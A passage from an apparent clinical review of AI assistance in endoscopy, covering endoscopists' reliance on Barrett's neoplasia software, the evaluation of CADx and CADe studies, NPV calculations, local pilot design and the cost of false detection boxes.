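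*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing the results of people using AI with those of the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. In the Barrett's data, assisted endoscopists did better than unassisted endoscopists but not better than the AI alone. Either the unassisted endoscopist or the AI, or both, was right in 950 readings (92%), so someone who always knew which to believe could have done better than either.

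These results don't justify blind deference in a clinic. More than half of the trial's videos contained neoplasia, a far higher share than endoscopists see in routine surveillance, and all the videos came from one hospital. The software's accuracy also varied within the trial. It was right on only 38 of the other 49 videos (78%).

### Percentages that need their denominators

According to the abstract by Roser and colleagues, participants disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of all cases and changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The 9% is a mistake. In the table, it is 11 of the 122 decision changes made while the software was right. Participants changed 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or 4.4%.

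The 16% is correct as a share of all readings (165 of 1,034), but endoscopists disregarded the guidance in 19% of the readings where it was correct. Roser and colleagues also suggest that blind trust would have led to about 16% more correct assessments, but this leaves out the 55 readings that endoscopists got right against the software. If they had followed every output, they would have gained 165 correct readings and lost those 55, for a net gain of 110 readings, or about 11 percentage points.

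### Confidence, unstable output and difficult videos

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 9 after each reading. Confidence rose when they had the software and fell when they lost it, although their accuracy did not fall. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not they performed better. Average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when participants corrected an error, and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The second increase was not statistically significant, but there were only 31 such changes. It was also no smaller than the first, so greater confidence after changing an answer did not indicate that the new answer was better.

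Participants' confidence still gave some indication of whether their answers were correct. Among non-experts in private practice, Meinikheim and colleagues found that unaided answers had a specificity of 82% when confidence was high and 38% when it was low. With the software, these figures were 79% and 47%. The software raised the overall share of high-confidence answers from 63% to 71% of readings, but the specificity of those answers stayed about the same in all three groups of non-experts.

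Roser and colleagues call a prediction stable if the heat map stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without a break, and unstable if it came and went at the same spot for more than three seconds in total. Stable predictions accounted for 82% of the changes that corrected an error but only 37.5% of the changes that introduced one.

Stability was a useful clue to whether the software was right. Across all 96 videos in the trial, 39 of the 47 stable warnings of neoplasia were right (83%), compared with 8 of the 14 unstable ones (57%). An endoscopist was reasonable to give less weight to a flickering heat map, even if she sometimes got the answer wrong as a result. Roser and colleagues propose that software should display its uncertainty, but they did not test this.

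More than half of the participants were wrong on 10 of the 96 videos. Six of these showed no neoplasia, and false alarms in such videos mostly involved irregular surfaces, or the tongues and islands of Barrett's tissue that extend into normal lining. The other four showed neoplasia, and errors in them were associated with unstable heat maps, long Barrett's segments and inconspicuous lesions.

The software often failed on the same videos as the endoscopists did. One of the four neoplasias it missed was a low-grade dysplasia that none of the six experts recognised either. In the 1,034 readings, the endoscopists' first diagnosis was right 73% of the time when the software was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. In 79 readings, both were wrong and the endoscopist stayed wrong. Neither the correction rate nor the retention rate includes these readings, because the endoscopist and the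 software agreed. Training endoscopists to rely better on the software would do little for such cases.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

Roser and colleagues attribute all 165 wrong final diagnoses made despite correct software output to algorithm aversion, but the data do not justify this. As the curriculum defines it, aversion follows from seeing the software make a mistake, and the procedure they describe included no step for telling participants when the software was wrong. The participants also had little previous experience with AI-assisted endoscopy. Conservatism bias would fit the 154 readings that stayed wrong just as well.

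Some of the 154 may not involve a rejected diagnosis. In the original trial, a neoplasia answer was correct only if the participant also marked the right place for a biopsy. Roser and colleagues mention localisation errors, which suggests that they kept this rule. A participant who agreed with the software that there was neoplasia, but clicked beside it, would then appear in the table as having ignored correct output.

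In the remaining 11 readings, the endoscopist correctly agreed with the software at first and then changed to a wrong answer. A second look at the video or a biopsy spot that moved off the lesion would explain this more simply than distrust of the software. The claim that experts were especially prone to such changes rests on 5 readings by experts and 6 by non-experts.

In interviews afterwards, many participants could not say why they had disregarded the software, except that it "did not feel right". Some found parts of the interface hard to understand, and in some cases the video did not show the lesion as the endoscopist would have examined it. Aversion may still have played a part. Researchers could test this by letting participants see the software make an obvious error and checking whether they follow its later output less often.

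### Where simpler measures go wrong

Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for observing decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Following advice more often also doesn't help if the advice is wrong. The Barrett's participants who answered the survey rated the software's predictions as fairly trustworthy (3.4 to 3.8 out of 5), but the group as a whole corrected only about a third of the errors that the software could have helped them correct.

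Agreement with the software is easy to count, but much of it would occur even if endoscopists never saw the software's output. The endoscopists' final diagnoses matched the software's in 814 of the 1,034 readings (79%), if two wrong answers count as agreement. In 708 of those 814, the endoscopist's diagnosis had already matched the software's before the endoscopist saw any output.

The same problem affects the older way of measuring over-reliance and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It counts every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was correct. The two methods give opposite impressions when applied to the Barrett's data.

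| | Traditional view | Discordant cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 99 of 154 (64%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Under-reliance | 165 of 880 (19%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |

When their own diagnosis differed from the software's, these endoscopists mostly kept it, usually wrongly. On the traditional view, however, they seem to accept far too much of the software's output. The traditional figure for over-reliance includes the 79 readings in which the endoscopist was wrong before seeing that output. The traditional figure for under-reliance is low because the endoscopist needed no correction in most of the 880 readings.

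Overall accuracy matters most to patients, but it can improve even when judgement doesn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Being more willing to follow advice will raise accuracy wherever most of the advice is right. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy.

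The gain from following the software also depends on the software's quality. In the Barrett's study, following the software corrected 86 errors and introduced 20, a gain of 66 readings. If the software had been right in only half of the 310 disagreements, and the endoscopists had kept the same correction and retention rates, they would have corrected about 56 errors and introduced about 44, a gain of only about 11 readings.

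## Judging a system before using it

How much an endoscopist gains by following a system depends on how often it is right about her own patients. Before buying, a unit has only the manufacturer's figures and the published studies to go on, and these describe particular lesions, operators and versions of the software. It helps to ask the following, in this order:

1. On which images did the developers train and test the system?
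2. Which lesions and patients did the researchers leave out?
3. Who operated the endoscope, and with what equipment?
4. How did the researchers count "no-prediction"?
5. Which version of the software did they test?
6. Does the result describe the system alone or endoscopists using it?

### Reading a validation study

A small, clean test set can produce an impressive figure. Bencardino and colleagues describe a Barrett's system by Ebigbo's group that reached 100% specificity, but the test used 62 images, and the endoscopist had to freeze the video before the software could analyse it. Fockens's group later tested a system on video from 15 centres, filmed without first zooming in on the neoplasia. With its help, general endoscopists' sensitivity on video rose from 67% to 79%. This result is more believable, but it comes only from Olympus equipment, so a unit with Fujifilm endoscopes would need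 separate evidence. The type of clinic also matters, and Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, point out that researchers have tested computer-aided detection (CADe) mostly in academic practices rather than community ones.

Exclusions tend to remove difficult cases. Two groups that built diagnostic software for Barrett's left out low-grade dysplasia, mainly because they had no reliable pathological diagnosis to compare the software's output with. In the bowel, sessile serrated lesions are the difficult group. Every voter on Koh and colleagues' Asia-Pacific panel accepted, a quarter with some reservation, that computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) cannot yet reliably tell these lesions from hyperplastic polyps. A study that excludes them, or classes them as non-adenomas, will not count leaving one in the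 patient as a mistake.

Results may not carry over to patients at unusually high risk. The CADLY2 trial enrolled people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, AI assistance did not significantly improve adenoma detection at expert centres, and CADx was no better than the experts at telling neoplastic lesions from others.

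How "no-prediction" results are counted can change a system's reported accuracy considerably. Suppose CADx examines 200 polyps, labels 180 and gets 162 right. Its accuracy is 90% on the polyps it labelled but 81% on all 200. A developer could raise the first figure just by making the system withhold more labels. An endoscopist needs both the accuracy and the share of polyps that received a label, because she has to diagnose the rest unaided.

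Software is updated faster than new evidence about it appears. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), the largest randomised study of GI Genius, used devices that American veterans' hospitals received between October 2022 and February 2023. The FDA most recently cleared GI Genius in May 2026. The manufacturer should be able to say what changed in between and how it tested the changes.

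The last item on the list is the easiest to overlook. In an Italian multicentre study cited by Koh and colleagues, the negative predictive value (NPV) for tiny polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon was 91% when endoscopists used CADx and 86.7% for CADx alone. Only the first figure meets the American threshold of 90%. If a brochure quotes the 91%, that figure reflects the work of those Italian endoscopists as well as the software.

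Koh and colleagues' table of CADx studies shows how much such details can affect a result. Two single-centre studies reported NPVs of 97.6% and 94.1% for these polyps. The NPV was 80.6% in a multicentre study in Singapore and 66.7% in another multicentre study, in which the endoscopists' NPV was 78.6%. The products and definitions differed, so the table can't show that single-centre testing inflates accuracy, but a unit that has seen only one favourable study should look for a multicentre one.

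### The same system in two clinics

Part of that spread could arise even if every system were equally accurate, because NPV depends on the proportion of polyps that are adenomas. For example, if a system with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity assessed 1,000 polyps in each of two clinics, its NPV would be lower in the clinic where more of the polyps were adenomas.

| | Clinic A: 35% adenomas | Clinic B: 65% adenomas |
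|---|---|---|
| Adenomas | 350 | 650 |
| Adenomas wrongly called non-adenoma | 35 | 65 |
| Non-adenomas correctly called non-adenoma | 520 | 280 |
| All "non-adenoma" calls | 555 | 345 |
| NPV | 94% | 81% |

The system passes the 90% threshold in clinic A and fails it in clinic B, though nothing about the software has changed. If *p* is the share of polyps that are adenomas, the general formula is:

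NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

With these accuracy figures, NPV falls to 90% when *p* is about 47%. In one study of tiny polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, 40% were neoplastic, which would give the system an NPV of about 92%. In three pooled studies covering the whole colon, 53% were, and the same system would have an NPV of about 88%.

An endoscopist considering diagnose-and-leave therefore needs figures for the rectum and sigmoid colon, which can be hard to find. Rizkala, who presented results by location in 2024, told MDedge that most papers cover either the entire colon or only its last part. A unit can calculate its own share of adenomas from a year of pathology reports and put it into the formula. The result will still be approximate, because sensitivity and specificity can also change when one clinic's adenomas are flatter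 or smaller than another's.

### Does CADx improve the diagnosis?

A CADx system can meet a threshold and still add nothing if the endoscopist would have met it without help. The better studies therefore compare endoscopists' performance with and without the software.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy*, Barua and colleagues (2022) tested a CADx system in Norway, the United Kingdom and Japan. The study, which was not a randomised trial, included 892 polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon of 518 patients. Endoscopists classified each polyp as neoplastic, non-neoplastic or uncertain, then removed it for histology. The system works with an endoscope that magnifies the polyp surface far more than usual, so the results are weak evidence of how CADx performs on ordinary equipment.

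| | Visual inspection | With CADx |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for neoplasia | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| High-confidence assessments | 74.2% | 92.6% |

The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33). With CADx, sensitivity rose from just below ESGE's 90% standard to just above it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 86.8% to 93.1%, so the true value could be on either side of the standard. The clear change was in endoscopists' confidence in their diagnoses, which could matter in practice because only polyps diagnosed with high confidence can go without examination by a pathologist.

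A larger body of data does not show that CADx makes endoscopists more confident in their diagnoses. Hassan, Rizkala and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps*, pooled 11 studies of real-time CADx, with 7,400 tiny polyps from anywhere in the colon. Three of the studies, with 4,086 polyps, allowed a direct comparison between endoscopists with and without the software. Endoscopists were confident about 89.4% of the polyps with CADx and 87.8% without it, which was not a significant difference.

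Among the confident diagnoses, 14.3% were wrong with CADx and 16.2% without it. The pooled risk ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.98), so the software may prevent about two errors per hundred confident diagnoses. Hassan and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low and concluded that CADx brought neither benefit nor harm to resect-and-discard, although their figures show a small benefit. About one confident diagnosis in seven was still wrong with CADx, and a unit planning to discard the tissue should give that error rate more weight than the two-point improvement.

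Results for the diagnose-and-leave strategy are similar. In a companion analysis, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, Hassan, Misawa and colleagues estimated that endoscopists would wrongly leave 7.5% of neoplastic polyps in place with CADx and 8.2% without it. The share of polyps that could avoid removal was 58.4% with CADx and 55.4% without. Neither difference was significant. The endoscopists did not leave the polyps in place, and they might have been more careful if they had.

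The effect may be small because the participating endoscopists were already good. In an American study at six centres, which Koh and colleagues also cite, sensitivity was 90.8% with CADx and 90.7% without. Another reason may be that endoscopists don't use the labels well. Djinbachian and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial that compared CADx alone with endoscopists assisted by CADx. According to MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, accuracy was similar, and CADx alone agreed better with the follow-up intervals that pathology would have given. In the Italian study, by contrast, endoscopists improved on the software's NPV. Whether endoscopists' review of the software's output helps therefore seems to depend on the system and on the people using it, and a unit can't assume that its own endoscopists will raise or lower accuracy.

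Such mixed results fit the caution that NICE and the Asia-Pacific panel have shown about CADx.

### Does CADe find more adenomas?

For CADe the randomised evidence is much larger and mostly favourable. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a network meta-analysis, combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients to compare products that had mostly been tested separately. It found, with moderate confidence in the evidence, that three products raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) compared with standard colonoscopy: ENDO-AID by 26%, CAD EYE by 18% and GI Genius by 15%. These are relative increases, so a 15% increase would raise an ADR from 40% to 46%.

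The effect on dangerous lesions is less certain. *Computer-aided detection may improve detection of polyps and adenomas* (Wong and Su, 2024) summarises an earlier meta-analysis in which CADe raised the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. The average number of advanced neoplasms was similar with and without it, although endoscopists detected advanced lesions at a slightly higher rate with CADe.

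Not every product has shown an effect, so a unit offered PolyDeep can't rely on the results for ENDO-AID. In *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, 240 patients each had two colonoscopies in succession, so the researchers could count what the first had missed. Expert endoscopists missed 21.3% of adenomas with PolyDeep and 18.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

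Results have been weaker outside trials. Dominitz and colleagues write that studies in everyday practice have generally failed to show a benefit. Most of these studies compare colonoscopies done before and after a unit installs the software, or done with and without it as the endoscopist chooses, so other differences between the groups can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Dominitz and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly selecting which veterans' hospitals received GI Genius and leaving endoscopists free to work as usual. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, gives the results for more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

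| | ADR before | ADR after |
|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 facilities without | 51.8% | 51.1% |

According to the news report, the likelihood of finding an adenoma was 22% higher with CADe after adjustment. The raw percentages give 22% only as an increase in the odds. With CADe, about five more patients per hundred had at least one adenoma detected, a relative increase of about 10%. That is smaller than the 15% from the pooled trials of the same product but within their range of uncertainty (8% to 22%). For GI Genius, at least, the gap between trials and practice may be smaller than the earlier studies suggested. The British COLO-DETECT trial, reported in MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy's 'Intelligent' Module Ups Polyp Detection*, also favoured GI Genius in routine colonoscopy.

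The most important gap in the study by Dominitz and colleagues is that it had no data on polyp size or advanced neoplasia, so they couldn't tell whether the extra adenomas were important. Cancer detection did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did detection of sessile serrated lesions after adjustment.

### Why trials and practice might disagree

Endoscopists in most trials know when the software is on and that someone is counting what they find. They may search harder with CADe, or less hard without it, and either would inflate the software's apparent benefit. A Montreal group led by von Renteln designed a trial to remove this effect. *Artificial intelligence AI assisted real time adenoma detection during colonoscopies*, reproduced by Veeva, appears to be its registration. The investigators assign patients to a room with or without GI Genius. They don't tell the endoscopists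 that a trial is under way, and the endoscopists may leave the software off. The endoscopists can still see whether the software is on, but they have no reason to search differently for the sake of the study.

The group has since described the finished study as a concealed multicentre trial. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial without giving its results. Tundra Space, another site that republishes registrations, lists a planned enrolment of 1,596. If ADR without the software is about 40%, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of seven percentage points, but only about a 50% chance of detecting the five-point rise seen in the veterans' hospitals. A null result would therefore be evidence against a large effect but would not rule out a modest one.

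Barkun and colleagues favour another explanation, that endoscopists use the software differently in ordinary practice than in trials. After the trial they interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Most late-career doctors stopped using the software because they found the boxes distracting and saw little benefit. If trial protocols keep everyone using CADe steadily and ordinary work does not, the average benefit will shrink even with the same software. This is plausible, but 13 interviews without detection rates cannot establish it, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The veterans' study partly fits this explanation. Use was voluntary there too, but about three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey said they used CADe in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. However, people who like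 a tool may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

Skilled endoscopists might also have less to gain. Koh and colleagues report that CADe helps most where ADR is low, and one recent trial seems to support this. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan and found a significant increase in adenoma detection only in an exploratory subgroup with a positive stool test, mostly from diminutive adenomas. The veterans' study is the best evidence against this explanation. Its endoscopists already had a high ADR, and ADR rose by a similar amount in all five bands of previous performance. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected a different result.

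Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten German examiners with over ten years' experience had an ADR of 34.5% with the EndoMind system and 32.9% without it, in 914 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those figures, runs from about 4 points worse to 8 points better. The five-point gain in the veterans' hospitals is well within that range, so the small difference here is not good evidence that the system has no effect.

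These explanations are compatible. The concealed trial is most relevant to the first. Testing the second requires data on when endoscopists had the software running, which the veterans' study lacked for individual procedures.

### Why expert panels disagree about CADe

Panels looking at broadly the same trials have given different advice. The Asia-Pacific panel backed CADe as the preferred choice for cancer screening where it is available. The statement passed with 81.4% of the vote, just over the 80% needed, but only 37% accepted it without reservation. The others hesitated because of cost and the lack of data on later cancers. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) stayed neutral, and the *BMJ* guideline advised against CADe.

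The main difficulty is knowing how much patients benefit from the detection of more adenomas. Trials measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), so the effect on cancer, which is what patients care about, has to be estimated. The Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox* gives the AGA panel's figures as 11 fewer cases of colorectal cancer and 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. The panel did not consider a higher ADR sufficient proof of fewer cancers.

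A large rise in adenomas detected can produce only a small benefit because most of the extra ones are tiny. According to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one cancer. Each removal can also bring the next colonoscopy forward. In Hsu and colleagues' subgroup, the additional adenomas led to more intensive follow-up under the American guideline. Panels that understand the trials equally well can therefore reasonably disagree about recommending CADe, depending on how they weigh the avoided deaths against thousands of extra procedures.

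A hospital faces the same choice when it decides whether to pay for CADe. The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy it for all its facilities after seeing its ADR results and staff survey. A unit short of colonoscopy appointments might see the same results and decide it can't handle the extra follow-up.

### A local pilot

However good the published evidence, a unit should check a new system on its own patients and equipment. Mori and colleagues ask for indicators from before, during and after the introduction. For CADx, the endoscopist also needs a polyp-by-polyp record:

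- the polyp's size, shape and location, the imaging mode and the quality of bowel preparation
- the endoscopist's own diagnosis and confidence, spoken aloud before the label appears if the system allows it
- the software's label, including "no-prediction" and labels that kept changing, and the software version
- the final diagnosis
- the pathologist's report, with sessile serrated lesions counted separately

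During the pilot, every polyp has to go to the pathologist, including those that both the endoscopist and the software classify as harmless. Otherwise nobody will discover the wrong "non-adenoma" calls, which are the errors that matter. Colleagues could review recordings instead, but *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* notes that there is no settled method for such audits and that their accuracy compared with pathology is unclear.

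The usual mistake in a pilot is stopping too early. The table below shows how uncertain an observed NPV of about 94% is after different numbers of "non-adenoma" calls. The range is the 95% Wilson confidence interval.

| "Non-adenoma" calls | Correct | Range for the true NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 50 | 47 | 84% to 98% |
| 100 | 94 | 88% to 97% |
| 200 | 188 | 90% to 97% |
| 300 | 282 | 91% to 96% |

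After 20 calls, the result could come from a superb system or a poor one. At this accuracy, the whole range lies above 90% only after about 220 calls. In clinic A of the earlier example, 555 of every 1,000 polyps received a "non-adenoma" label, so 220 such calls would require about 400 tiny polyps from the rectum and sigmoid colon. Barua and colleagues found 892 eligible polyps after assessing 1,289 people, so at their rate a unit would need nearly 600 patients. At 40 colonoscopies a week, the pilot would last more than three months. Polyps from the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the unit would need even more of them.

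Estimating sensitivity precisely likewise requires many adenomas. If the software correctly labels 45 of 50 adenomas, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 79% and 96%.

A few weeks are still long enough to reveal a bad system. Suppose 8 of the first 30 "non-adenoma" calls turn out to be adenomas. If the true NPV were 90%, a result at least that bad would occur less than 1% of the time. The unit should then stop relying on the label and look for a cause, such as the wrong imaging mode or a mix of polyps unlike those in the validation studies.

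A short pilot of CADe provides almost no evidence about its effect on ADR. A unit needs about 1,500 colonoscopies before the change and another 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* followed three endoscopists at a rural medical centre, each with several hundred examinations in each period. ADR rose for all three, but the increase was statistically significant for only one. A family doctor's increase from 30.4% to 37.2%, over 316 and then 390 examinations, could have been due to chance.

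A comparison group helps as much as a large sample does. In the veterans' study, 55% of endoscopists who started below an ADR of 40% reached it after their facility received CADe. So did 20% of those at facilities that did not receive it, because some endoscopists who have a poor year will do better the next year with or without CADe. In the first weeks, a unit learns less from its ADR than from withdrawal times, the number of harmless specimens it sends to pathology, and how often its endoscopists switch the software off.

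## Responding to detection prompts during the examination

In routine use, detection software prompts the endoscopist many times per examination, and most prompts mark nothing of interest. The preprint *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 live colonoscopies with a CADe system. The software boxed all 60 lesions that expert reviewers identified on the recordings, but it also drew 817 false boxes, so only about one box in 15 marked a lesion. The endoscopist also has the harder task of searching just as carefully when there is no box on the screen.

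### Look, judge, dismiss or inspect

An endoscopist can deal with most detection boxes at a glance. She recognises a fold, a bubble or a scrap of stool and goes back to her search. If she is unsure, she pauses to rinse the marked spot, add a little gas or change the angle. Stool usually washes away and a fold tends to flatten, while a polyp stays where it is. If something is still there, she moves in and examines it as she would any lesion she had found herself.

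It makes sense to look at every box, because a look takes about a second and an overlooked adenoma may stay in the bowel for years. But a box alone is not enough reason to call something a polyp. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short videos to 21 doctors and nurses, once with boxes from GI Genius and once without, three weeks apart. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each and twelve contained only false boxes. Participants mistook normal lining for a polyp in a median of 4 cases without the boxes and 6 with them, and these mistakes increased among both novices and experienced participants.

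How long a box lasts is a useful clue to whether it is false. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, ran two systems on the same test videos and counted 226 false boxes in total, only three of which lasted more than two seconds. A box that stays in place on a steady picture therefore deserves a closer look. It may still be false, though, and false boxes that lasted over a second fooled Troya's participants more often than shorter ones did.

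A detection box that flashes only briefly can still mark a real polyp. In *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, five systems or versions marked only 51% to 68% of the frames that showed a polyp. If a box vanishes before the endoscopist has worked out what it marked, she can hold the view for a moment and see whether it returns.

The display also affects what the endoscopist has to do. *Toward a Human-Centered AI-assisted Colonoscopy System in Australia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that EndoBRAIN uses a sound and yellow highlights in the corners of the picture instead of a box, so she has to find the suspicious spot herself. CAD EYE can show the spot's position on a separate map, but she has to look away from the bowel to read it.

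### What a false box costs

Luo and colleagues used an eye tracker below the monitor to record the gaze of nine senior endoscopists, who had each done at least 5,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted a box as false if it appeared when no lesion was in view and lasted at least two video frames. False boxes appeared 2.77 times a minute. A false box attracted the gaze if, within half a second of its appearance, the eyes moved towards it continuously for at least a tenth of a second. Of the 817 false boxes, 533 (65.2%) did so. The boxes were on the screen for a median of 0.27 seconds but occupied the gaze for a median of 1.1 seconds.

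As a rough estimate from these figures, an endoscopist would see 19 false boxes in a seven-minute withdrawal (about the average in the study) and look towards 12 or 13 of them. At 1.1 seconds each, those looks would take about 14 seconds, or 3% of the withdrawal.

The estimate uses the median in place of the mean, so it is probably too low. In 72 of the 533 cases the gaze had not recovered when the five-second observation window ended, and the researchers left these cases out of the median. Counting each as 4.5 seconds would raise the total to about 20 seconds. Earlier work cited by Chung and colleagues found that false boxes lengthened withdrawal by only about 1%. The two results are compatible, because an endoscopist can keep withdrawing the instrument while looking at a box. In that case the examination takes no longer, but she searches some of the lining less well.

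The boxes seem to draw endoscopists' eyes, but they probably didn't cause all of the eye movements in the 65.2%. Their eyes move constantly during a search, and some of those movements will be towards a new box by chance. The live part of the study had no examinations without software, so nobody knows how often the endoscopists would have looked towards the same spots anyway. In a separate experiment, five endoscopists watched 60 clips without boxes and again two weeks later with them. Their gaze moved closer to the marked spots when the boxes were visible, but only by 26 pixels on average, about half a centimetre on the screen they used.

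Luo and colleagues tested only the June 2023 version of EndoAdd, and their analysis is descriptive, without significance tests. They did not measure whether false boxes caused anyone to miss a lesion. The 14 seconds are useful mainly as an order of magnitude. They suggest a small, repeated interruption, which would matter most if it came while a real polyp was crossing another part of the screen.

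It is also unclear whether very short boxes are harmless. Chung and colleagues argue that endoscopists are unlikely to pay much attention to a false box that lasts less than a tenth of a second. But in the video experiment by Luo and colleagues, the typical box lasted only a thirtieth of a second, and participants' gaze moved towards 48.6% of the boxes. Without a baseline for ordinary eye movements, we cannot be confident either that such short boxes draw attention or that they do not.

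A manufacturer's figure for false alarms means little without a definition. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021) note in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* that definitions vary, and that a common one counts every activation, however short. The GI Genius clearance file lists over 100 false bursts per patient, most under half a second, while a study cited by Luo and colleagues reports 2.4 false boxes a minute for the same product. Endoscopists also raise false alarms, and in a comparison on still images, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* that a CADe system raised no more than the endoscopists did.

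### Do fewer false boxes improve detection?

The most direct evidence comes from Chung and colleagues, who compared two systems from the same developers. Eight endoscopists at a health-check centre in Seoul examined 3,047 people, some without software, some with system A and some with system B, which was designed to produce fewer false boxes.

| | No software | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
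| False boxes per minute in test videos | – | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| Time to first box on a polyp | – | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| ADR | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with no clinically significant lesion among the polyps removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

The percentages in the last row are shares of the patients who had polyps removed. After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, ADR was 11% higher in relative terms with system B than without software (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). System A made no clear difference to ADR but led to more unnecessary removals. This increase was clearest among the endoscopists who usually found the most adenomas. Chung and colleagues suggest that careful searchers respond to more of the boxes.

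They attribute the difference in ADR to a "crying wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make people pay less attention to real ones. That may be right, but the systems also differed in their training. The developers trained system B on images of 8,756 polyps and system A on images of 3,121, though system A had three times as many images in total. They also gave system B only sharp, well-focused frames. Both systems marked all 80 polyps in the test videos, so the test could not show whether system B was better at finding difficult ones. In patients, its advantage over system A was clearest for flat adenomas and those in the first half of the colon. Better training could explain this as easily as fewer false alarms.

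The study was not randomised either. The room determined whether a patient's examination used software, and the endoscopists knew when it was on, although they did not know what the researchers were testing. A simple version of the crying-wolf explanation also fits poorly with the results from the American veterans' hospitals, where ADR rose with GI Genius, whose false-box rate is closer to system A's. Chung and colleagues suggest a target of fewer than ten false boxes per colonoscopy, but they base this on their own experience.

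Reducing false boxes can also make a system mark real polyps less consistently. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* ran three commercial systems, in six settings, on clips from 300 Norwegian colonoscopies. The most sensitive systems also gave the most false alarms. In the direct comparison of five systems or versions, one setting of Olympus's Endo-AID put false boxes on 2.5% of frames and the other on 0.6%. The setting with fewer false boxes still found nearly every polyp, but it marked polyps in 53% of the frames that showed them rather than 66%. An endoscopist who chooses that setting should expect the boxes on real polyps to flicker more.

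### When no box appears

CADe analyses the camera image, so it can mark only lining that the endoscopist has brought into view. Glissen Brown and colleagues, as reported in MDedge's *'Deep learning' AI shows benefit in colonoscopy in U.S. population*, divide missed adenomas into those that were hidden from the camera and those that were at least partly visible in the image but that the endoscopist did not notice. The software can help with the second group, but not with a polyp hidden behind a fold or under a pool of fluid.

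Chen and colleagues interviewed three gastroenterologists, who named several places where polyps are hard to find, including the inner wall of the ascending colon, the bend near the liver and the junction of the sigmoid colon and rectum. The gastroenterologists added that poor withdrawal technique, a hurried withdrawal or a badly cleaned bowel can lead to missed polyps with or without AI. An endoscopist who withdraws too fast may see very few detection boxes because she has shown the camera too little of the lining.

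Even a polyp in full view may get no box. In the Norwegian comparison, sensitivity ranged from 84.9% to 98.7% depending on the system and setting, so between 1 and 15 of every 100 visible polyps went unmarked. A box can also appear too late. GI Genius took a median of 1.2 seconds to mark a polyp in Troya's videos, but between 3.3 and 6 seconds for the five it was slowest to mark. Four of those five were also among the five that participants took longest to find unaided. This is weak evidence, from only 17 polyps, but it suggests that the absence of a box is least reassuring for the lesions an endoscopist is most likely to overlook. There may also be no box simply because detection is paused.

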